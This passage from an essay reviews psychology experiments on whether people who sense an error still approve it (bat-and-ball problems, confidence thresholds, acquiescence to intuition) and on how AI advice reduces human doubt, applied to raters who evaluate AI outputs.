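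Only 30% solved the problem. Those who got it wrong averaged 16.5 on the questionnaire, compared with 8.8 for those who got it right, and both groups scored about 2 for the control problem. This is the strongest evidence that people who make this error feel uneasy about it. But the result may exaggerate the feeling, because the questionnaire described the sensation before asking whether students had experienced it. Gangemi and colleagues accept that some students may have reported a feeling that the questions suggested. Suggestion alone wouldn't explain the low scores for the control problem, but students might have been more willing to accept the suggestion after a problem that looked tricky.

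Other researchers have found that people who get such problems wrong are mostly quite sure of their answers. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) compared people's confidence on the test's three problems, including the bat and the ball, with their confidence on general-knowledge questions. In two studies with about 150 German students in total, people were as confident in their wrong answers to the reflection problems as in their correct answers to the quiz. In the first study, they thought they had solved an average of 2.4 of the three reflection problems, but they had actually solved 1.9.

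The comparison with the quiz is weaker evidence than it seems because the students underestimated their own knowledge. On average, they thought they had answered 9.6 of the 18 questions in the second quiz correctly, but they had answered 11.4, so their confidence in correct quiz answers was a low standard for comparison. In two further studies, which used control problems more like the reflection problems, people were less confident in their wrong answers to the reflection problems than in their correct answers to the controls. Some controls in one of these studies required real arithmetic, such as finding the price of a piece of fruit when it and a $6.71 cake cost $8.47 together. This makes it less likely that people lose confidence on the bat-and-ball problem only because its usual control is so easy.

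Mata argues that researchers have been too quick to treat *lower* confidence as *low* confidence. In the study with the cake, the average confidence in wrong answers to the tricky problems was still 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9. In all four studies, people were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, an ability called resolution, when the problem had a tempting wrong answer. Even on those problems, resolution was far from zero, because people were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

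Mata's explanation is that, as in the earlier experiment with Almeida, most people who give the tempting answer have no other answer in mind. Some may not have taken in the part of the problem that creates the conflict. Mata and Ferreira (2018), in *Response*, describe eye-tracking research in which people who answered correctly were more likely to pay attention to the crucial premises. Someone who reads "costs $1.00 more than the ball" as "costs $1.00" has correctly solved a different problem and may have no reason to feel uneasy. Mata and Ferreira add that they are not suggesting that people who answer wrongly are generally insensitive to conflict.

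Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick tried for years to get people to abandon the 10-cent answer to the bat-and-ball problem. Their 2023 paper, *The formation and revision of intuitions*, covers 59 studies with 72,310 participants, according to the abstract quoted in *Now here's a tour de force for ya* (2024). In one version of the problem, the total was $110 and the correct answer was $5. Most people still answered $10 when asked to consider whether the answer could be $5, as Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* recounts. In another version, the researchers told people that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter the number 5, and 23% still got it wrong.

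Telling people they were wrong didn't always lead them to correct their answer. Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents after the researchers told them it was incorrect. Meyer and Frederick call people who then correct their answer "careless" and those who don't "hopeless".

People who keep a wrong answer aren't necessarily certain of it. Someone who fails to copy a 5 into a box may not have read the instruction, and Marginal Revolution suggested repeating the experiment with money at stake, in case some people were joking. A person could also feel uneasy about 10 cents but have no better answer. But the results suggest that any doubt was too weak or vague to lead people to the mistake, even when the researchers pointed them towards it.

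*The perks of having second thoughts*, from CUHK Business School, describes an experiment in which Meyer and Frederick told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. Another group had to work out the prices, given that the two cost $110 together and the bat cost $100 more than the ball. Most of them came up with the same $100 and $10. The researchers then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone in the first group thought so, but three-quarters of the people who had produced the prices themselves said they did. Meyer thinks an early mistake corrupts the later reasoning that would otherwise expose it. If he's right, people can check a wrong answer and feel no doubt, even when the check is a simple subtraction.

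### When the answer is someone else's

Most of these people were judging their own answers, and the experiment with the two prices suggests that it's easier to see a mistake in somebody else's numbers. The participants in that experiment also had an advantage over most evaluators, because the researchers asked them the exact question that would reveal the error, whereas nobody asked Dana whether 12 times 15 cents is 18 cents. An evaluator who first works out an answer herself, and makes the same mistake as the AI, may react more like the group who defended their own prices.

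Janssen, Velinga and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing biased reasoning*, tested directly whether people sense conflict in other people's decisions. Their 159 participants solved some problems themselves and also evaluated decisions that other people had made in short stories. In both cases, participants were less confident when there was a conflict. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an evaluator's work, and it suggests that people can sense a conflict even when they didn't produce the answer. Response times were a less reliable sign of conflict on the new tasks, so it would be risky to infer doubt from how long an evaluator takes to respond.

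Raters like Dana usually choose between two answers, as students did in a second study by Gangemi and colleagues. The 148 students chose between 5 cents and 10 cents instead of coming up with a price, and 34% chose correctly. Those who chose wrongly scored 14.2 on the questionnaire and those who chose correctly scored 11.3, a gap of about 3 points, compared with almost 8 in the first study. If the scores were bell-shaped, a random student who got the problem wrong would feel worse than a random student who got it right about 88% of the time in the first study but only 66% of the time in the second, where 50% would mean no difference between the groups.

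Gangemi and colleagues suggest that the tempting answer looks familiar in print, which makes even people who choose correctly question their choice. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. By contrast, Mata describes a study in which people became much less confident in their wrong answers once they saw the correct one as a possibility. Dana also saw the correct figure, but it didn't have that effect on her.

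### How common is felt doubt?

Probably about half of the people who answer base-rate and conjunction problems wrongly feel some doubt, or perhaps somewhat more. The bat-and-ball problem may produce doubt more often, given the size of the drop in Paris and the Italian students' reports of unease. Doubt appears much less common on syllogisms and more complicated probability problems, though there is less evidence about those.

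The doubt is usually mild. People who get these problems wrong typically report being 65% to 80% confident, and Mata cites studies in which the figure was 85% or 91.5%. Someone who is 75% sure of a wrong answer has a doubt that could be worth recording, but wouldn't say she had noticed an error.

The conflict is also unusually easy to sense in these problems, because they are a few lines long and everything needed to spot the mistake is on the page. Many errors in AI output are harder to sense, because they sit in the middle of a long text or conflict with something the reader would have to look up or work out. Dana's case is in between. The wattage, the hours and the price were all in front of her, but she would have had to do two multiplications to see that "18 cents" didn't fit them.

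## Why does doubt often fail to change the verdict?

A person who senses an error still has to correct it. Psychologists have often assumed that the correction follows more or less automatically. In a well-known model by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, a fast process called System 1 produces an intuitive answer, and a slower one called System 2 may correct it. In models of this kind, a wrong answer usually survives because the error went unnoticed. Risen argued that detection and correction are separate steps, and that people can detect an error without correcting it. Otherwise it's hard to explain why smart, emotionally stable adults act on superstitions they know to be false.

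### Acting on an intuition known to be wrong

Superstitions are a weak test of this idea because people lose nothing by following many of them, such as knocking on wood "just in case." Walco and Risen (2016), in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, looked for acquiescence in games where following an intuition lowers the chance of winning. People counted as acquiescing only if they had a faulty intuition, acknowledged that it was irrational, and followed it anyway.

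In the first study, 201 people could win $3 by drawing a red marble from one of two trays. Tray A had 10 red marbles and 90 white ones, a 10% chance of winning. Tray B had 1 red and 8 white, an 11% chance. Tray A was tempting because it had more red marbles. For a control group, tray A had 1 red marble and 9 white ones, which left the odds the same but removed the temptation. Participants said which tray felt luckier, which one they should choose on reason alone, and which one they wanted.

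More people chose the worse tray when it had more red marbles. But among the 190 who had correctly named the better tray, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.16). Walco and Risen accepted that this study didn't meet their third criterion.

In one study, 150 people played for $5 hidden in one of three envelopes. Some picked an envelope, wrote their name on it, and then could swap it for both of the others, which would raise their chance of winning from one in three to two in three. The rest chose between one envelope and two. Among the 118 people who knew that two envelopes were the better bet, those who had written their name on an envelope were more likely than the rest to settle for one (p = 0.025).

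The other study used blackjack. Players with a hand of 13 against a dealer's 4 tended to feel that they should take another card, although they had a better chance of winning if they didn't. Even players who correctly named the better move often went against it. They did this much less often on a comparison hand where intuition and the best strategy agreed.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making* describes a study about American football that was added to the research when it was published in 2017. The researchers asked 400 people to imagine coaching a team that is narrowly ahead and has one attempt left to gain four yards. Participants could punt (kick the ball away) or go for it, and they saw the chances of winning for each option. For 205 of them, the scenario was one in which intuition conflicted with those numbers. Of these,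 81 felt that punting was better but recognised that going for it was the sounder choice, and more than half of the 81 still punted.

Across the four studies, between 30% and just over 50% of the people with a faulty intuition knowingly followed it. These percentages exclude people who faced the conflict but did not have the faulty intuition. In the football study, just over half of the 81 people with the intuition followed it, or about a fifth of the 205 who faced the conflict. Gagnon, Banks and Rusconi (2021), in *Moderators of Acquiescing to Intuition*, found this acquiescence in four more studies, though it depended partly on the task and on how reflective people were.

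Some of this may not be acquiescence in the strict sense. Daniel Walco suggests that people acquiesce more readily when they can tell themselves the case is an exception. But a participant who decides that league-wide averages don't apply to her team has discounted her doubt and no longer believes that punting is wrong. The envelope game is ambiguous for a different reason. Swapping away the $5 would feel worse than never having had it, and someone might accept lower odds to avoid that regret. Walco's account allows for this, since he thinks people give in when ignoring their intuition seems worse than ignoring reason.

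If so, raising the stakes should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Innumeracy and incentives* reports a similar experiment with marbles, in which offering money reduced irrational choices roughly in proportion to the amount. Some of those choices were presumably honest mistakes, so the result doesn't show how much money reduces acquiescence in particular. A rater who earns the same for either label has no such financial incentive.

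The figure of 30% to 50% is also weak evidence of how often evaluators knowingly approve errors. Walco and Risen asked people outright which choice was rational, and in the football study they supplied the odds. Dana would have had to work out the $1.80 unprompted. Evaluators can acquiesce only after they have recognised the error, and most who have a doubt haven't yet done so.

### How sure is sure enough?

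Often, an evaluator thinks an output is probably right but might be wrong. Whether she should approve it depends on how bad it would be to approve a wrong output compared with rejecting a right one.

Suppose that approving a wrong output costs L, rejecting a right one costs K, and correct verdicts cost nothing. The evaluator thinks the output is right with probability p. If she approves it, she makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so her expected cost is (1 − p)L. If she rejects it, her expected cost is pK. Approving is the cheaper option when

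(1 − p)L < pK

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + K)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, which depends on how bad each mistake is. It is 0.5 if both mistakes are equally bad (L = K), and 0.9 if approving a wrong output is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one (L = 9K).

Whether a doubtful evaluator should approve an output depends on L, the loss from approving a wrong output, and K, the loss from rejecting a correct one. If she is 70% sure the output is correct, approving has an expected loss of 0.3L and rejecting has one of 0.7K. When L = K, she should approve, because 0.3K is less than 0.7K. When L = 9K, she should reject with the same level of doubt, because the expected loss from approving rises to 2.7K.

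For many preference labels, L = K is a fair approximation, because wrongly picking A is about as bad as wrongly picking B. Dana was 65% sure of A, so she was right to pick it, given what she believed. The ten-point drop in confidence that De Neys and colleagues measured would also rarely change such a verdict, since someone who goes from 85% to 75% is still well above 50%. If the threshold were 0.9, that person should reject the output at either level of confidence. Mild doubt therefore matters a lot when a wrong approval would do a lot of harm, and hardly at all when it wouldn't.

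The formula leaves out the option of checking. If a check takes effort C and always reveals the truth, it's worth doing when C is less than the expected loss from the better immediate verdict. For the evaluator who is 70% sure, that means less than 0.3K when L = K and less than 0.7K when L = 9K. Dana could have done her sum in about ten seconds. If the label was worth collecting, her mistake was probably choosing without checking, rather than choosing A.

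Given her doubt, an evaluator is unreasonable to approve an output if her confidence is below the threshold for approval or if she skips a check that the risk of error justified. An evaluator who acquiesces is almost always below the threshold, because she already believes the output is wrong. But a reasonable approval can still be an error. If an evaluator is well calibrated, three in ten of the outputs she approves at 70% confidence will be wrong.

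### Do people act as if they had a threshold?

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) provides the standard evidence. In their model, a person finds the best answer she can and estimates the probability that it's right. She gives the answer if that probability reaches her threshold, and otherwise withholds it. The threshold depends on what she stands to gain or lose.

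They tested this on 71 students at the University of Haifa with 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. The students first answered every question, guessing if necessary, and rated their confidence. They then retook the test and could leave questions blank. Some students gained one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, while others gained one and lost ten. By the formula above, the threshold should have been 0.5 for the first group and about 0.91 for the second.

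Students had been 89% confident, on average, in the answers they gave the second time and 29% confident in the ones they withheld. A single confidence threshold for each student accounted for 92% of these decisions. So when people can decline to answer without penalty, their doubt strongly affects what they do.

The students' thresholds averaged about 0.61 under the smaller penalty and 0.84 under the larger one, which was still less strict than the payoffs implied. This is partly understandable, because they knew they would never have to pay a loss out of their own pockets. But Koriat and Goldsmith's method gives an upper bound for each threshold, so the real ones may have been lower. If evaluators adjust in the same way, some who work on high-stakes outputs will approve at 85% confidence when they should require 90%.

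*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Participants solved multiple-choice analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to…", rated their confidence, and then either submitted the answer or clicked "I don't know". One group of 63 started with a bonus of 60 pence, lost 4 pence for each wrong answer they submitted, and earned nothing for right ones. K is therefore zero and the threshold is 1, so anyone who only wanted the money should have clicked "I don't know" whenever they weren't certain.

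Only one person opted out of every problem. The group opted out of 23% of problems on average, about twice the rate under ordinary payoffs, and was 81% confident in the answers it submitted. Perhaps these people enjoyed solving the problems, or felt they were there to answer them. An evaluator may similarly feel that her job is to give verdicts, even when withholding one would be wiser.

In Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, 30 students answered a mixture of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, which had a tempting wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, for example, many people confidently say Sydney. The correlation between the students' confidence and whether they were right was only 0.26 on deceptive questions, compared with 0.90 on ordinary ones. They still relied on confidence almost as much when deciding whether to answer, with a correlation of 0.88 on deceptive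 questions and 0.95 on ordinary ones. The students were acting on their confidence (control), but on deceptive questions they were bad at judging whether they were right (monitoring). A company wouldn't fix poor monitoring by urging its raters to act on their doubts.

### Settling for less as time passes

People's confidence thresholds can also fall while they work on a problem. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, calls this the diminishing criterion model. According to the model, people want to be quite sure before they give a quick answer, but they settle for less confidence the longer they spend on a problem.

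In the first experiment, 44 students solved puzzles in which they had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". They rated their confidence in their current best idea after three seconds and then every 15 seconds until they finished. Their confidence rose as they worked on a puzzle, but they ended up less confident on puzzles that took them longer.

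In one group, students began the second-fastest quarter of their puzzles about 33% confident and kept thinking. On the slowest quarter, they submitted answers at about the same level. After more time on a puzzle, they accepted a level of confidence that hadn't been enough after a few seconds.

Half of the students had a "don't know" button, and 19 of those 22 used it, after almost a minute on average. They still submitted slow answers they had little confidence in. In a second experiment, with misleading problems like the bat and the ball, only 6 of 20 students used the button, although the group got fewer than half the problems right. Ackerman and Thompson note that final confidence can be as low as 20% even when people are free to say they don't know.

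A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that slow answers feel less right because they were hard to find. That could explain why confidence is lower on slow puzzles, but not why students kept working at 33% confidence early on and stopped at 33% later.

I don't think the falling threshold has to be a lapse. Someone who is 33% sure after three seconds can expect more thought to help. After a minute without progress, she has less reason to expect that, and stopping may be the best use of her time. Whether her answer is good enough to submit is a separate question that depends on L and K.

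The threshold doesn't fall on every task. In the 2026 paper, Ackerman found that it fell for analogies, but not in a reanalysis of an earlier experiment with general-knowledge questions, where people were about as confident in their slow answers as in their quick ones. Perhaps people feel they're making progress when they think longer about a puzzle, whereas they mostly either know a fact such as a date or don't know it.

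She also found a second, lower threshold, below which people give up. Average confidence in the answers they opted out of ranged from about 30% to 47% across the groups and was unrelated to how long they had spent. People whose confidence is between the two thresholds keep thinking. On a task like the analogies, the upper threshold falls as they think, while the lower one stays the same. So someone who remains 55% sure will eventually submit an answer without any new reason to believe it. Submitting at 55% is fine if the consequences of a mistake justify a threshold of 50%, but it is a serious problem if they justify 90%.

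Dana's rereading of "18 cents" fits this description. She looked again, learned nothing, and moved on. But evaluators may differ from people solving puzzles, because failing to find a fault in somebody else's answer is some evidence that there isn't one. The strength of that evidence depends on how the evaluator checked, and rereading a sentence is a poor way to find an arithmetic error.

### Doubts that people can't put into words

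People can evidently act on a doubt without explaining it, at least when nobody asks for an explanation. Koriat and Goldsmith's students didn't have to give a reason for leaving a question blank, and they followed their confidence closely when deciding whether to answer. Dana's inability to say what was bothering her may therefore not be enough to explain why she approved.

When an evaluator has to choose between two answers, a vague doubt can lower her confidence without changing her choice. Suppose Dana is 80% sure that A is better, and then feels uneasy without knowing why. The unease might come from the figure in A, from the subject, or from being tired. If she can't tell which, it should make her less sure of her judgment in general and move her towards 50%, but not below it, because it gives her no reason to think B is better. If she chooses A unless her confidence in it falls below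 50%, a doubt like this will never change her verdict, however strong it is. She would need evidence that favours B, such as a suspicion about the 18 cents in particular.

If evaluators had to be 90% confident that an answer was correct before approving it, a vague doubt could be enough to reject it. Similarly, an inspector who feels uneasy about a bridge can close it for the day without identifying a specific fault.

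It's less clear whether the unpleasant feeling of having made an error leads people to correct it. Ackerman and Thompson pointed out in 2017 that the experiments on this feeling hadn't let participants change their answers. The feeling might not prompt more thought the way a low feeling of rightness does.

### The extra work of rejecting

Rejecting an output often takes more effort than approving it, for instance because the evaluator has to explain what's wrong. Suppose this extra effort costs her E, whether or not the output is right. Rejecting now has an expected cost of pK + E, and the threshold becomes

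p > (L − E) / (L + K)

If L = K and E = 0.4K, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.3, so an evaluator would approve an output she thought had only a 35% chance of being right.

There is some evidence that people act on doubt less often when doing so costs them something. In the general-knowledge experiment that Ackerman reanalysed, participants gained 2 pence for a right answer and lost 2 pence for a wrong one. One group could click "I don't know" for free, and did so on 41% of the questions. Another group had a "Get help" button instead, which cost a penny and let them try the question again later with another participant's answer as a hint. They used it on 17%.

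A small charge seems to have had a large effect, but the two buttons weren't equivalent. Submitting an answer with probability p of being right is worth 4p − 2 pence on average. If a hint raises that probability to q, asking for help is worth 4q − 3 pence. Help was therefore worth buying only if the hint improved the chance of a right answer by more than 25 percentage points, and many participants may have sensibly doubted that it would. Some may also dislike asking for help. So the result is consistent with the idea that the cost of rejecting suppresses doubt, but isn't strong evidence for it.

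The formula also hides a conflict of interest. L and K fall mostly on the developer and the people who use the AI, whereas E falls on the evaluator. If nobody will ever trace a mistake back to her, her personal L may be close to zero. If E is larger than her personal L, her threshold is below zero, and approving is better for her whatever she thinks of the output. Her approval would then be reasonable for her but not for the developer. Even a conscientious evaluator could do this, because a few minutes of extra work on each rejection are much more noticeable than a small effect on a model she'll never see.

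### Being useful and deferring to others

People also give firmer answers than their confidence supports because they want to be helpful. Asked when the French Revolution began, someone who isn't sure could say "1789" or "in the eighteenth century". The vaguer answer is safer but less useful. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave answers too precise to meet their own standard of confidence, especially when they knew little about the subject, even though they could be as vague as they liked. The researchers concluded that people try to be both informative enough and confident enough, and often give up confidence when they can't be both. A rater might feel the same pressure to give a clear verdict.

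Embarrassment seems to matter less, at least among strangers online. Ackerman expected participants to opt out more often when the button said "Better skip it" than when it said "I don't know", which admits ignorance, but they used the two buttons about equally (15% and 13% of the time). An employee whose manager reads her verdicts might be more sensitive to the wording.

Deference to other people could work in two ways. Suppose a reviewer is 40% sure that an output is acceptable, and then learns that a senior colleague has approved it. She may take this as evidence and become 75% sure, which is sensible if the colleague is usually right. Or she may remain 40% sure but approve the output because contradicting him would be awkward. The awkwardness then acts like a large E. Her recorded verdict is the same either way, so someone would have to ask how confident she was before and after hearing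 of his approval to tell which had happened.

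## Does advice from an AI remove doubt or outweigh it?

Advice from an AI, like a senior colleague's approval, could remove a person's doubt. She could also stay doubtful and follow the advice anyway, perhaps because she feels the mistake would be the AI's rather than hers. A developer who asked evaluators how sure they were would learn about the doubt only in the second case.

To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to know how confident people were and what a wrong answer would have cost them.

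### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants faced six hard questions about details in films, such as a character's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers picked details that the model nearly always got wrong, so that people who relied on it weren't simply delegating to a reliable tool.

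In Study 1a, people without the AI declined 36% of the questions and people with it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b the researchers showed people saved responses. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

These two results fit both explanations. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so even someone who thought the AI was probably wrong had no reason not to type in its suggestion. The researchers also counted a hesitant reply such as "green?" as an answer, so some people who no longer said "I don't know" may still have been unsure.

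The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In Study 4, the AI's suggestion appeared automatically beside each question, and the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. People without the AI got 27% of the questions right, while people with it got 7%. They would have scored about the same by copying every suggestion, because only one or two of the 18 match the researchers' list of acceptable answers. So some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

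### Confidence and the cost of a mistake

In Study 2, 812 people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. When nothing was at stake, confidence averaged about 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

Other participants in Study 2 gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Because the gain and the loss were equal, people who wanted to make money should have declined whenever they were less than 50% confident. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published averages.

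| With money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 38% | 74% |
| Questions declined | 21% | 2% |
| Questions answered correctly | 33% | 17% |
| Share of submitted answers that were right | 42% | 18% |
| Average result over six questions | 7 cents lost | 38 cents lost |

The confidence of people with the AI was well above the threshold for answering. If they had been right 74% of the time, as they believed, each answer would have earned them nearly 5 cents on average, so answering was sensible given their beliefs. Their control (deciding whether to answer) fitted their confidence. The problem was largely in their monitoring (judging whether they were right), because only 18% of their answers were correct.

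People without the AI had the opposite problem. Their average confidence in the answers they submitted can't have been much above 48%, even if they rated their confidence at zero whenever they declined. They got 42% right, so their monitoring was fairly good. But they answered almost four-fifths of the questions, including many that they should have declined by their own estimate.

On this evidence, the AI mostly removed doubt rather than outweighing it. Marcoccia and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, that people need less certainty before responding when they have a fluent answer in front of them. That may also happen, but it isn't needed to explain these results, because confidence of 74% would clear the original threshold. The researchers say their experiments can't distinguish between changes in trust, effort and monitoring.

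Some people probably followed the AI despite their doubts. The published statistics imply that people's average confidence had a standard deviation of about 23 points. If those averages followed a bell curve, around one in seven people with the AI averaged below 50% confidence, yet the group declined only 2% of the questions. People also rated their confidence after answering, when they may have wanted to justify what they had just written.

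Asking people to rate their confidence may also have changed what they did. With no AI and no money at stake, people declined 17% of the questions in Study 2 but 32% in Study 3, which left out the confidence ratings. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have encouraged people to guess. The two studies were separate experiments with different groups, so other differences between them could also be responsible.

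### Was it unreasonable to trust the AI?

People didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. If the AI tools people normally used were right about three-quarters of the time, 74% confidence was a reasonable starting point. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly, although all three failed on the hardest one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) points out that deferring to an AI can be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

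The mistake was to apply this general trust to questions where it wasn't warranted. Nobody has tested whether advice from an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. If it does, that might be a good thing, because most of the doubts people gave up would have been unfounded.

A better test of people's monitoring is to give them an AI that is sometimes wrong and see whether they can tell when. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven bat-and-ball-type problems, and most could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

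In the first experiment, people with access to the assistant consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without access solved 46% of the problems. People with access solved 71% when the assistant was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones.

So people were somewhat more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, by 20% to 7%. Their confidence showed less discrimination. It averaged 77% with the assistant and 65% without it, and it didn't fall reliably among people who had been given more wrong answers. In the third experiment, where people rated each answer separately, they were about equally confident whether the assistant was set to be right or wrong. (This includes problems on which they never consulted it, which would hide some of any difference.)

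Confidence still predicted correctness slightly. An answer given with 10 points more confidence had 22% better odds of being correct. At that rate, a person who had a 50% chance of being right when she was 60% confident would have a 64% chance when she was 90% confident. Asking people how confident they were would have helped to find some of the errors but missed many.

### What "cognitive surrender" covers

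Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem. Across their three experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 73% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. People rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in another 20% of cases, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in the remaining 7%.

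Counting cases this way doesn't show how closely anyone examined the answer. Someone would be counted as surrendering if they worked on the bat-and-ball problem for a minute, arrived at 10 cents, and then found that the assistant agreed. So would someone who doubted the assistant's answer but couldn't think of a better one. At least three of the four states of mind that could lie behind Dana's approval could produce the same behaviour: no doubt, an unlocated doubt and a discounted one.

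Many of the people who copied a wrong answer would have made a mistake without help. In the first experiment, people with no assistant got 54% of the problems wrong. If those who consulted the assistant would otherwise have done as well as that group, the assistant raised their error rate from about 54% to about 80%, and they would have made roughly two-thirds of the copied errors anyway. In these cases the AI's answer supported a mistake that already felt right, which could be enough to settle a mild doubt.

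Few people would have thought of the AI's wrong answers to the film questions themselves, so these questions show that advice can introduce a new mistake. The reasoning problems mostly show that advice can reinforce a mistake people were already inclined to make.

### Money, time pressure and feedback

Marcoccia and colleagues expected money to make people decline more questions and predicted in advance that the AI would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three experiments that tested it. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payoffs appeared with every question, money raised the share of questions people declined from 32% to 41% without the AI and from 2% to 8% with it. In Study 4, the share again rose by about 6 points with the AI. It rose by about 5 points without the AI, but that rise could have been due to chance.

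People who had the AI therefore still responded to the cost of a mistake, but they were much less cautious to begin with. When money was at stake, they also consulted the AI less, on 4.5 of the six questions in Study 3 instead of 5.3, and gave more correct answers (16% instead of 11%). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI advice stops people from using their own judgment. But they were still far more willing to answer, and far less accurate, than people with no AI. The stake was only ten cents, and Marcoccia and colleagues don't know whether a larger sum or a threat to someone's reputation would have more effect.

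In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and found out immediately whether each answer was right. People in this group still followed most of the assistant's wrong answers, but they rejected 42% of them, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the assistant's correct answers (92% instead of 88%), so they were better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

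The experiment gave the same people both the money and the feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback on its own. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of them with an AI before answering those five again. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had been wrong every time persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the AI with the bad record persuaded them 48% of the time and the one with the good record 38%.

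Without feedback, five conversations with an AI that was always wrong didn't teach people to doubt it. Raters like Dana may never find out which of their labels were mistaken, and without that information even a careful rater has little chance to learn when her trust in a model is misplaced.

Time pressure had a less clear effect. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per problem followed 67% of the assistant's correct answers and 72% of its wrong ones. People with no time limit followed 80% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones. The deadline seems to have removed what little selectivity people had, but the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.10). When people with the deadline did reject a wrong answer, they usually failed to find the right one. Dana, with forty comparisons to finish, might also reject a figure without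 having time to find the correct one.

### Who gives up their doubt?

People who are unsure of themselves seem most open to advice. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party. When 200 people could choose whether to see a plan from ChatGPT, those less confident in their own planning were more likely to ask for it.

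In a second experiment, researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see the AI's plan. Seeing it made people more confident in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also made them more confident in themselves, but average self-confidence did not differ between the groups. The advice seems to have reduced self-doubt among people who started out unsure and lowered self-confidence among people who started out sure, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042).

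The researchers had secretly deleted three important steps from each of the AI's plans. People who saw the plans included 18% of the missing steps in their own, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. The advice made their plans more complete overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model plan instead of 44%, but it also made them less likely to notice what the AI had left out. An omission may be especially hard to sense because there is no wrong sentence on the page to notice.

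But people don't always give in to an AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge whether short personal stories, for example about a car accident, were true or contained lies. Each story came with a verdict, supposedly from a lie-detecting AI, on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true. The researchers told some people that the AI was 89% accurate and others that it was 54% accurate, and set its verdicts to match.

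The more confident the AI was, the further people's own ratings were from its verdict, especially when it called a story a lie. Part of this is arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and rates every story as probably true will be further from a confident accusation than from a hesitant one. The result shows that people didn't adopt the AI's certainty, but not that it put them off.

There is better evidence that they lost accuracy by resisting the AI's advice. If one true story and one false story are picked at random, the ratings of people with the accurate AI would put them in the right order 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI's own ratings and 57% for the ratings of people with the inaccurate AI. People with the accurate AI had clearly made some use of it, but not enough.

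In this experiment, people's own views outweighed good advice. Loconte and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate their ability to spot lies, usually assume that others are honest, and may be reluctant to accuse someone. Those who thought they were better than the AI also moved further from its verdicts. Hardly anyone is as confident of remembering what vehicle a character drove in an Italian comedy. Advice may therefore remove doubt most easily when people have no view of their own, as when Dana had no figure in mind for the cost of running the heater.

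### Seeking an answer and auditing one

The participants in these experiments wanted answers, or help producing them, and weren't checking the AI's work. Someone who had to name the colour of a turtle and didn't know it could get the answer from the AI. An evaluator is supposed to ask whether the AI's answer is wrong, which might make her doubt last longer. Evaluators could therefore do better than these participants, but that has to be tested on evaluators.

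An evaluator can't avoid seeing the AI's answer before she forms her own view, which may make her task harder. She is like the people in Study 4, who saw a suggestion beside every question and hardly ever declined to answer. But comparing two outputs may be easier, because the rater also sees when they disagree. Dana had 18 cents and $1.80 on the same screen, whereas nobody in the film experiments saw two conflicting suggestions for the same question.

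## Do people whose job is to check AI work approve errors while unsure?

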